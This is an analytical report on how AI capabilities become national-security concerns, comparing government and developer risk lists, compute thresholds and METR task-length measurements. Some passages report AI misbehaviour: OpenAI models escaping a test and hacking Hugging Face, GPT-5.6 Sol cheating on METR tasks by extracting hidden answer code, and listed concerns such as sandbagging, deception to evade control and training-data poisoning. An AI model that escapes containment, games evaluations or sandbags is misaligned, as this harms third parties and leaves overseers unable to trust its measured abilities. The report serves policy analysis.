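# How the AI Capabilities That Matter for National Security Change as AI Takes On Consequential Work

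## What makes an AI capability a matter of national security?

An AI capability is something that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do when it has suitable tools, instructions and computing time, such as translating a contract or finding a fault in a program. Most capabilities matter only to the people who use them, but governments treat the few that affect a whole country's power or safety as questions of national security. This group changes over time, because a skill that companies developed for office work can later prove useful to an army or a spy service, or become one that a country's essential services cannot run without.

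Writing computer code is an everyday use of AI that can also bear on national security. Most people who use AI to code do so for convenience. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, studied about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its coding assistant between October 2025 and April 2026. Few of those sessions would ordinarily interest a defence ministry. Yet Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study of Chinese AI for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats coding skill as evidence of military usefulness. Leading Chinese models solved about half of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software repairs. Remler took this score, and similar ones from a second test, as a sign that the models were already good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning in the Chinese armed forces. That is a lot to infer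 from a civilian test, and he concedes that public sources cannot settle how ready the models are for military work. But civilian and military uses are hard to separate, because, as he points out, code that a model writes for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

### Models, agents and authority

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer or a piece of code. Developers train it on large amounts of data, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, so that people can use them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

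An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. It may, for example, create files, act on the web or hand parts of the job to other agents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). An agent that writes a faulty program may also install it, whereas a chatbot would give the program to a person, who might notice the fault.

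Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. It affects what a model can do even after training has ended. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the developer OpenAI, observes that many tasks a model fails at low effort come within its reach when it has more computing power to reason with. More compute also lets a model make more attempts. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, imagines six experts, each paid $20,000 a month, who produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. It estimates that an AI system can generate and test a thousand candidate methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. The comparison favors the AI system, since most of the thousand will be worthless. But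 where answers are easy to check, even a tiny chance of success per attempt may be enough.

A dual-use technology serves civilian purposes as well as military or harmful ones. Coding skill is dual-use in an unusually direct way, because an owner who wants to repair a program and an intruder who wants to break into it both start by looking for the same fault.

A security problem can come from what a model can do, who can use it, or what people trust it to do. Who can use a model depends largely on whether its developer releases the weights. A company that keeps them private and sells use of the model over the internet can turn a customer away or withdraw the product. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and Bengio and colleagues warn in the Singapore paper that the risks of such a model spread irreversibly after release and that users can remove its safeguards fairly easily.

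Trust is harder to define, partly because the vocabulary is loose. *Lost in Definition*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, compares leading firms' definitions of "agent" and finds little agreement beyond some degree of autonomy. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey appears to count them as rudimentary agents. CSIS recommends that government buyers record what a system may start on its own, what needs a person's approval and who is responsible for the result. Without that record, a military staff might buy a modest planning assistant and later find that its officers had stopped debating the plans.

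### Ding and Dafoe's test

A strategic capability is one whose possession, denial or failure noticeably changes a state's power or security. Recognising one in advance is another matter. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a test for goods and technologies in general, which they condense into a formula:

*strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization*

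Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that decision-makers ignore because it falls on someone else. Here the decision-makers are firms or single branches of the armed forces, and the externalities fall on the rest of the country. Nationalization means the degree to which those externalities fall on one nation and not equally on its rivals; it does not refer to state ownership.

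The factors multiply, so a value near zero for any one of them makes the whole product small. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so it needs no special attention from top government officials. A new brewing technique might give its inventor a lasting lead, but beer matters little to a country's security. ITER, the 35-nation fusion project, is important and far too expensive for private firms to match, but its results will spread among many countries. Ding and Dafoe note that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if states have already taken all their effects into account. They give no units and use ones and zeros only to simplify factors that vary by degree, so the formula can make an argument more rigorous but cannot produce a measurement.

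Externalities of this kind arise, in their account, through three mechanisms:

- **Cumulative logic.** Experience and scale build barriers that latecomers struggle to cross. Chinese makers of aircraft engines still trailed the leading producers despite state support, because research is costly and the learning curve is steep.
- **Infrastructure logic.** Benefits spread so widely that no investor can collect payment for all of them. American railways between 1850 and 1890 let workers move, factories grow and food reach distant markets, and the railway companies captured only part of the gain.
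- **Dependency logic.** Supply comes from few sources, substitutes are scarce and someone can cut it off. Germany needed nitrates for explosives in the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply, and the British navy stood in between.

Ding and Dafoe put dates on their examples because whether something is strategic depends on circumstances. For nitrates, they give the dates 1914 to 1918. Steel became less strategic as its production methods became standard and spread. A change in suppliers or in a country's habits can therefore make a list of strategic technologies out of date, even if nobody invents anything new.

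### Two classifications of AI's effects

The formula helps decide whether an asset is strategic, but not what sort of power it affects. Two classifications from 2026 address that question for AI, using different categories.

Pruet and colleagues, who interviewed senior American security officials and experts, start from what a state must be able to do. First, it must deter attack and project force. Missile submarines, for example, deter attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, submarines still under construction would face detection methods that nobody had expected until long after those submarines had retired. Second, a state needs the resources behind national power. Compute may become one of them, though Pruet and colleagues leave open whether having ten times a rival's computing power would bring decisively faster discovery.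 Third, a state must understand its surroundings and adapt to them. AI might work out secrets from information that nobody thought to protect, and a rival might make discoveries inside a data centre with little outward sign. Pruet and colleagues expect the largest effects to be indirect, as with the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation that also extended the reach of European navies. OpenAI sells frontier models and benefits if they seem momentous, but the paper presents most of these effects as open questions.

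Remler starts only from threats that he attributes to Chinese AI. He sorts them by domain (kinetic, cognitive or economic-technological) and by which of two routes the harm takes to reach the United States.

| Domain | Direct use by the Chinese state | Worldwide spread of Chinese systems |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic: physical force or the threat of it | Better weapons, command networks and cyber operations | Hostile states and non-state groups gain capable models with weak safeguards |
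| Cognitive: beliefs and perceptions | Surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Openings for intelligence collection; spread of party-approved ideas |
| Economic-technological: resources, networks and markets | Industrial dominance | Dependence that Beijing can exploit |

The right-hand column is more useful outside the Chinese case, because harm by that route can occur without anyone giving a hostile order. The domains overlap more than the table suggests. Remler classifies cyber operations by purpose, putting offensive operations under the kinetic heading and computer espionage under the cognitive one, and accepts that a single operation can serve all three domains. Coding skill has no single place in either scheme, because it can help to attack a network, steal from it or run an industry.

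### Code completion and the power grid

Code completion is software that suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. It has some importance because much of the economy runs on software. Its externality is small because the employer pays for the tool and gets most of the benefit, several companies offer rival products, and a programmer who loses access can switch to another or type the lines by hand. Nationalization is low because people in most countries can buy or download something similar. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier in their Singapore paper, so a country shut out of the best products would not wait long for a fair substitute. The product of importance, externality and nationalization is therefore small.

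Suppose that the same model runs an agent that maintains the software of a national power grid. The agent reads fault reports, rewrites the control programs and installs the changes without waiting for an engineer. Its importance would be very high. The externality would also be large, because the utility keeps the savings on maintenance while hospitals, factories and military bases bear much of the loss in a blackout. The utility will therefore probably spend less on precautions than the country would want. Nationalization would be high too, because a blackout would harm one country and, in a conflict, help its rival.

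All three logics apply. Cheaper and steadier electricity helps every business, which is the infrastructure logic. A supplier whose agent has worked on the grid for years knows peculiarities of it that a newcomer does not. If that supplier is the only one and the engineers who understood the code have left, the country also depends on it much as Germany depended on Chile. Ding and Dafoe describe an older tradeoff of this type, in which oil offered the British navy faster ships with a longer range, but Churchill had to weigh that against replacing coal from British mines with imports from distant countries. They also warn of a "poisoned chalice", in which an adversary tampers with a component before it reaches the buyer. In AI, changing a single item of training data can be enough to plant a hidden weakness.

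The grid agent is strategically important because people have given it authority over something vital and have kept no ready replacement. How well the model writes code makes very little difference in this comparison. Even thorough tests of a model's skill can therefore miss when it starts to matter to the state.

### Can "strategic" cover anything?

A sceptic will object that almost anything can be called strategic if indirect dependence counts. Electricity depends on software, software on programmers, and programmers on their tools, so even code completion would qualify. The history of the word "strategic" supports this objection. In 1985 the political scientist David Baldwin observed that people had already been arguing for thirty years about what counts as a strategic good.

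Ding and Dafoe take examples of the damage from the United States in the 1980s, when the country was alarmed by Japanese competition. "High-tech" became a blanket label for strategic industries, and official trade figures for high-tech industries included scales and cash registers. When analysts counted by product instead of by industry, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion. In 1986 the government declared the entire machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports, which held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing American dependence on Japan. Officials knew that software was important but overlooked part of the problem with it. The Pentagon's weapons systems used some 400 programming languages and variants, each service defended its own practices, and no one effectively promoted a shared standard that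 would have benefited them all.

The test helps clear up this confusion. Anyone who calls an asset strategic has to name the harm or benefit that private actors ignore and show that it falls unevenly between rivals. Cash registers clearly fail. The chain from electricity to code completion also fails, because an ordinary coding tool is easy to replace. That answer would change if most of a country's programmers came to rely on one foreign assistant, because it would be harder to replace.

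Ding and Dafoe's framework has limits. They admit that its cut-offs are unclear in some cases, and they offer the Japanese case as an illustration, not as proof that states which apply the framework do better. Their three logics mostly concern assets that a country wants to build up or keep supplied. They fit misuse poorly, where the harm that a developer neglects comes from a stranger using its model. The third factor, nationalization, also fits poorly with dangers that all countries share. A model that helped someone start a pandemic might score low on it because rivals would suffer together, yet every government would consider the model its concern. The framework identifies what matters in competition between states, which is only part of national security. Even there, a high score does not justify a particular policy, since Ding and Dafoe warn that intervention brings cost overruns and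 favours for well-connected firms, and may do more harm than the market failure it was meant to correct.

The hardest part of applying the label to AI is deciding how specific to be, as officials must when they draw up lists of sensitive capabilities. With machine tools, the solution was to focus on a specific type, grinders for ceramics, where Japan dominated American imports. An AI model's skills are harder to separate. Pruet and colleagues note that marked improvements in mathematics, coding and writing tend to arrive together in the same model, so a government that wants to control one of these skills may end up controlling the others.

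## Which capabilities are on the official lists, and how have the lists changed?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have published lists of the capabilities they consider dangerous. Almost all include help with biological or chemical weapons and with attacks on computers. The lists differ on the rest. The newest American list, from June 2026, includes only cyber capability.

A list also needs a trigger, which is a checkable fact that determines which models the rules cover, such as the compute used to build a model, a test result or the type of user. The trigger can matter more than the list's wording, because even a well-described danger has no legal effect on a model that doesn't meet the trigger.

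### Washington's lists from 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed the first of the American lists in October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of what such a model might do: make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically in powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The definition was based on what a model could do, so a model with safeguards still counted.

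Biden also wanted the government to learn about models before anyone could test them, so he based the reporting rules on the amount of computation. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed, though real training runs are less efficient. The reports covered planned training, the protection of model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and the Secretary of Commerce could change the thresholds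 at any time.

The definition described capabilities, but the duty to report depended on compute. Gupta and Reddie, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, see this as the original mistake. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that Washington never settled what harm it wanted to prevent, so compute, a stand-in that was easy to measure, gradually became the goal.

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 told the AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body, to test at least two frontier models before release, with the developers' consent. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour by itself, or automate the building of other models with such capabilities. The last item put AI research itself on an American list. The memorandum assigned classified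 cyber tests to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and tests for nuclear risks to the Department of Energy.

Compute became the trigger again in January 2025, this time for a licence requirement. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion extended export controls from chips to the weights of advanced models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the framework used 10^26 operations to identify "controlled models". Open-weight models were exempt because anyone could already download them. For other models, the need for a licence depended largely on the destination. Close allies had easy access, while hostile countries could expect a refusal.

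President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and in May the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the diffusion framework. According to Gupta and Reddie, the department called the framework a burden on industry and harmful to diplomacy. It did not argue that the models were harmless. Gupta and Reddie conclude that officials could drop the rule without producing any evidence about misuse because the rule had never specified what misuse it addressed. They are right that officials had little to explain, but a more precise definition might not have saved the rule, since a new administration can read the same evidence and still care more about exports.

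Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept part of the older list. It warned of cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and explosives, and new security vulnerabilities, and it assigned the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. It did not name evasion of human control, one of Biden's three examples, as a national security risk. The plan set no threshold, so no model was officially on the list.

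### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, had alarmed officials, and Defense One (2026) reported that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5-Cyber had added to the concern, before Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the category of "covered frontier model". It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and a threshold above which a model is covered.

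No other capability counts, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the category. Compute does not count either, and a small, cheap model could qualify if it hacked well enough. The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" or, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, "covered frontier model" itself. What both terms cover depends on the classified tests.

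The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The phrase could refer to the threshold or to the decision on a particular model, but either way the NSA director decides. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises technology companies, calls this a significant choice because it puts an intelligence agency rather than a civilian standards body in charge of judging commercial products.

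The process is voluntary for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The company can also help choose those partners. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models for defence where appropriate. The designation can therefore mark a model as dangerous while making it more desirable to network defenders.

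Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section on frontier models authorises the government to require a licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This does not remove powers that officials hold under other laws, such as those on export control.

Secrecy has some advantages. A published test would show foreign governments what American agencies fear most, and a company could train a model to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also makes the list hard to use. Ropes & Gray warn that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. The administration met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House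 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security, which concerns threats such as cyberattacks. It also notes that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the problems. Outsiders would have the most trouble noticing that the criteria were too narrow, because they would have to know what the tests leave out.

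### OpenAI drops persuasion

Developers keep their own lists, which determine what they test for before release. In late 2023, OpenAI began with four tracked categories, each graded from "low" to "critical": cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats. In April 2025, OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* reduced them to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. Nuclear and radiological capabilities moved to a lower tier of "research categories", according to *OpenAI sharpens focus on safety with updated Preparedness Framework*. That tier also includes long-range autonomy, self-replication, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

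OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A plot to release a pathogen could meet all five criteria, but propaganda is less likely to, because it is an old practice and its harm usually builds up slowly over many messages, which makes it hard to measure.

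OpenAI said it would deal with the risk of persuasion by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for misuse after release, Fortune (2025) reported. These measures replace a test before release. Some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update as a whole but criticized a different change, the end of a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose.

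Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework already covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The addition covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. In May 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds only for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and left cyber operations for further study. By June 2026 cyber capability was the only test for the new category in Trump's order, partly because of Anthropic's own model.

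These differences come mostly from what each company was willing to call severe and thought it could measure, so they do not show that one company's models were more persuasive than another's. They could still have a considerable effect on national security, since influence over a population's beliefs is a whole domain in Remler's classification of threats.

### The European and Chinese lists

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories developing the most capable models must assess: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.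 The European Commission can also designate models below the EU threshold.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers a much wider range of risks, from defects inside models to cyberattacks, knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, disruption of employment and the escape of AI from human control. A national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team released it in September 2025. The framework is guidance, not law, and has no compute threshold. It grades risk by where people use a system, how capable the system is and how many people use it. The 2024 edition, issued when China was already under American chip controls, had included supply chains that foreign governments could cut off, a clear case of what Ding and Dafoe call dependency logic.

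| List | Capabilities or risks named | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, October 2023 | CBRN weapons; automated cyberattack; evasion of human control | Compute: over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Secretary of Commerce |
| US memorandum, October 2024 | Cyberattack; CBRN weapons; autonomous malicious behaviour; automated building of such models | Test results, with developers' consent | AI Safety Institute, NSA and Department of Energy |
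| US weights rule, January 2025 | No single capability | Compute of 10^26 operations, closed weights, and destination | Commerce Department |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Company's test results | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN weapons; automated AI research | Company's test results | Anthropic |
| EU code, July 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Compute over 10^25 operations, or designation | European Commission |
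| US Action Plan, July 2025 | Cyberattack; CBRN weapons and explosives; new security vulnerabilities | Tests, with no threshold | CAISI, with developers |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research | Company's test results | Google DeepMind |
| Chinese framework, September 2025 | Broad range, including cyberattack, weapons knowledge, social effects and loss of control | Setting, capability and scale of use | No single body; guidance only |
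| US order, June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Classified test result | Director of the NSA |

### Is 10^26 operations still a useful line?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This bears directly on the compute trigger. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes training below that level to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that get more capability from the same compute.

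A strict 10^26 rule would therefore have missed most of a leading developer's output in 2026. SB 53, California's AI safety law, still uses that number to define a frontier model. A fixed threshold weakens predictably as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of skill halves every year. A model that took 8 × 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 10^26 in 2026, and could fall just under the threshold without being any less dangerous.

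Kaplan said "most," so there may be exceptions. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10^26. If he is right, the old threshold would still have covered the models that most worried officials. The original post also cites a clarification on social media that the figures include the later stages of training, so the totals are not low because those stages were left out.

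Compute has also proved a poor guide to narrower military systems. Gupta and Reddie cite small models that Ukrainian forces run on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. They also cite Zhousidun, a Chinese-made dataset for training software to pick out radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. These examples show that compute thresholds miss some military AI, but they are weaker evidence against the 2023 order, which was meant to cover general-purpose models, not every weapon that uses software.

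Gupta and Reddie would define the danger by intended or demonstrated effects and track it with continually updated tests. But their own definition of "weaponization" is also too broad, because it covers any AI capability that creates "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which could include a good logistics program.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes from its own projections that regulators would have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it keeps the number of models manageable as compute gets cheaper, but also lets through more of the efficient models that Kaplan describes.

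Compute nevertheless has practical advantages over the alternatives. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a capability until the model exists. The number is fairly easy to calculate, and large clusters are hard to hide. Epoch AI still calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, and Kaplan himself considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues only that a high figure should prompt closer scrutiny, such as tests and risk assessments, and that what happens next should depend on the results. It also recommends that regulators update the threshold and use other measures alongside it.

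Used this way, compute is a reasonable first filter. A false alarm means some paperwork and a round of testing for the developer, so the threshold can be set well below the compute used to train frontier models. The 2023 order was close to this design, since it required only reports and let the Commerce Department revise the number. The weights rule of January 2025 tied an export licence to the same figure, which made errors more serious. A harmless model above the threshold could lose foreign customers, and a dangerous one below it could leave the country without review.

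Better filters are possible, but each has weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But Radar Digital reports figures from Kaplan's post in which three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Later training, in which a model learns by trial and reward, can add skills without improving that loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more of this later training, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors.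 It would also give independent evaluators access to the company's internal processes.

### Foresight and reaction

The 2023 order described automated discovery of software flaws more than two years before Mythos alarmed Washington. It also named evasion of human control, and both concerns proved correct. But by the time the cyber threat looked urgent, Trump had rescinded the order, and his administration built a new process around that one threat. A demonstration of skill prompted the new order, before any disaster had occurred. But attention narrowed to the demonstrated capability, and the new category omits biological weapons, which had been on every earlier American list of named capabilities.

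California's experience looks more like a reaction to an incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill, SB 1047, and later signed the narrower SB 53. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The following month OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

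These cases suggest that experts can often name a dangerous capability years ahead, but binding rules and political attention tend to come only after a demonstration or an accident. Two American orders and one state law are not much to generalise from, and the experts' record looks better than it is partly because people remember the warnings that came true. A longer list of warnings would contain more false alarms. Persuasion may turn out to be a false alarm, or a danger that OpenAI stopped tracking too early.

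All the lists are weaker on capabilities that become important through ordinary use. The American, European and company lists concentrate on attack, manipulation and loss of control, so they would not cover an agent that became essential to a power grid unless it also posed one of those risks. China's framework comes closer to covering such an agent, because it takes into account where and how widely people use a system. None of the lists has a separate entry for mathematics, although it underlies the encryption that protects government secrets. Executive Order 14409 might cover a model that breaks codes, if the NSA counts code-breaking as a cyber capability, but the tests that would settle this are classified.

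## How does a useful capability become a strategic one?

The official lists mostly name capabilities that look dangerous from the start. An everyday skill, such as writing code or drafting plans, can become strategic later in any of five ways. It may become reliable over long tasks, or cheap enough to use on a huge scale. It may combine with tools and other skills. People may give the system authority to act. Someone else may gain or lose access to the system, even if the system itself doesn't change. In Ding and Dafoe's formula, reliability, scale and tools mostly raise a capability's importance, authority raises its externality, and a change in access alters its nationalization.

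### Reliability over long tasks

A long task usually fails if any necessary step fails, so a small difference in reliability per step has a larger effect when there are more steps. The table below illustrates this for a task of 100 steps that succeed or fail independently. The chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the hundredth power.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing, no repairs | Chance of finishing if the agent repairs nine errors in ten |
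|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

An agent that gets 95 percent of its steps right would seem competent to someone who watched it for a few minutes, but it would finish only about one in 170 tasks that require 100 correct steps in a row. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent is hard to notice in any single step, but it turns an agent that usually fails at such tasks into one that usually succeeds.

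An agent's ability to correct its own errors matters even more. If an agent notices and fixes nine errors in ten, a 95 percent success rate per step is effectively 99.5 percent. That agent completes the whole task 61 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for an agent that makes fewer errors but never corrects them.

An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. A coding agent can run its program and see it crash, whereas an agent that writes an intelligence assessment may get no sign of a mistake for months. This may help explain why progress has been uneven. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It warned that other work might not have gained as much. The agent must also catch the error before it does damage, because it can rewrite a faulty file but may not be able to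 recall a payment.

Real errors cluster on particular tasks rather than occurring independently. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that took a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group. Clustering also makes the average misleading. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its 100-step tasks and 98 percent of steps right on the other half. It averages 99 percent per step and finishes 57 percent of the tasks, compared with 37 percent if its errors were independent. But its owner still needs to know which half a new task belongs to.

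A practical sign that a capability is becoming strategic in this way is that the people supervising it stop reading each step and check only the finished job.

### How much work can agents complete?

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of reliability over long tasks. METR gives AI agents and skilled professionals the same self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the time that the people need as a measure of difficulty. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

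*p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. It does not measure how long an agent can run by itself. When agents succeed, they usually finish much faster than people.

The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the required success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only about 70 minutes. As an illustration, the same curve would put its 99 percent horizon at roughly 20 seconds, though METR does not publish such a figure because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.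 The curve is also sensitive to a few odd failures. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, because better results on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. The pace has surprised people who study it closely, including Ajeya Cotra,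 who now works at METR. In January 2026 she predicted that the 50 percent horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 60 hours. The older task set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR estimated that a single person's time on a task could easily be three times too long or too short. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version,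 but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Cheating can distort the results even more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it exploiting faults in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. An organisation that checks agents' work automatically could face the same problem, since an agent that games the checks will look reliable.

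The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real paid projects. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. According to The Decoder, the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average.

The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, compared with about 21 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Opus 5.5. Much of the latest rise therefore comes from a single model.

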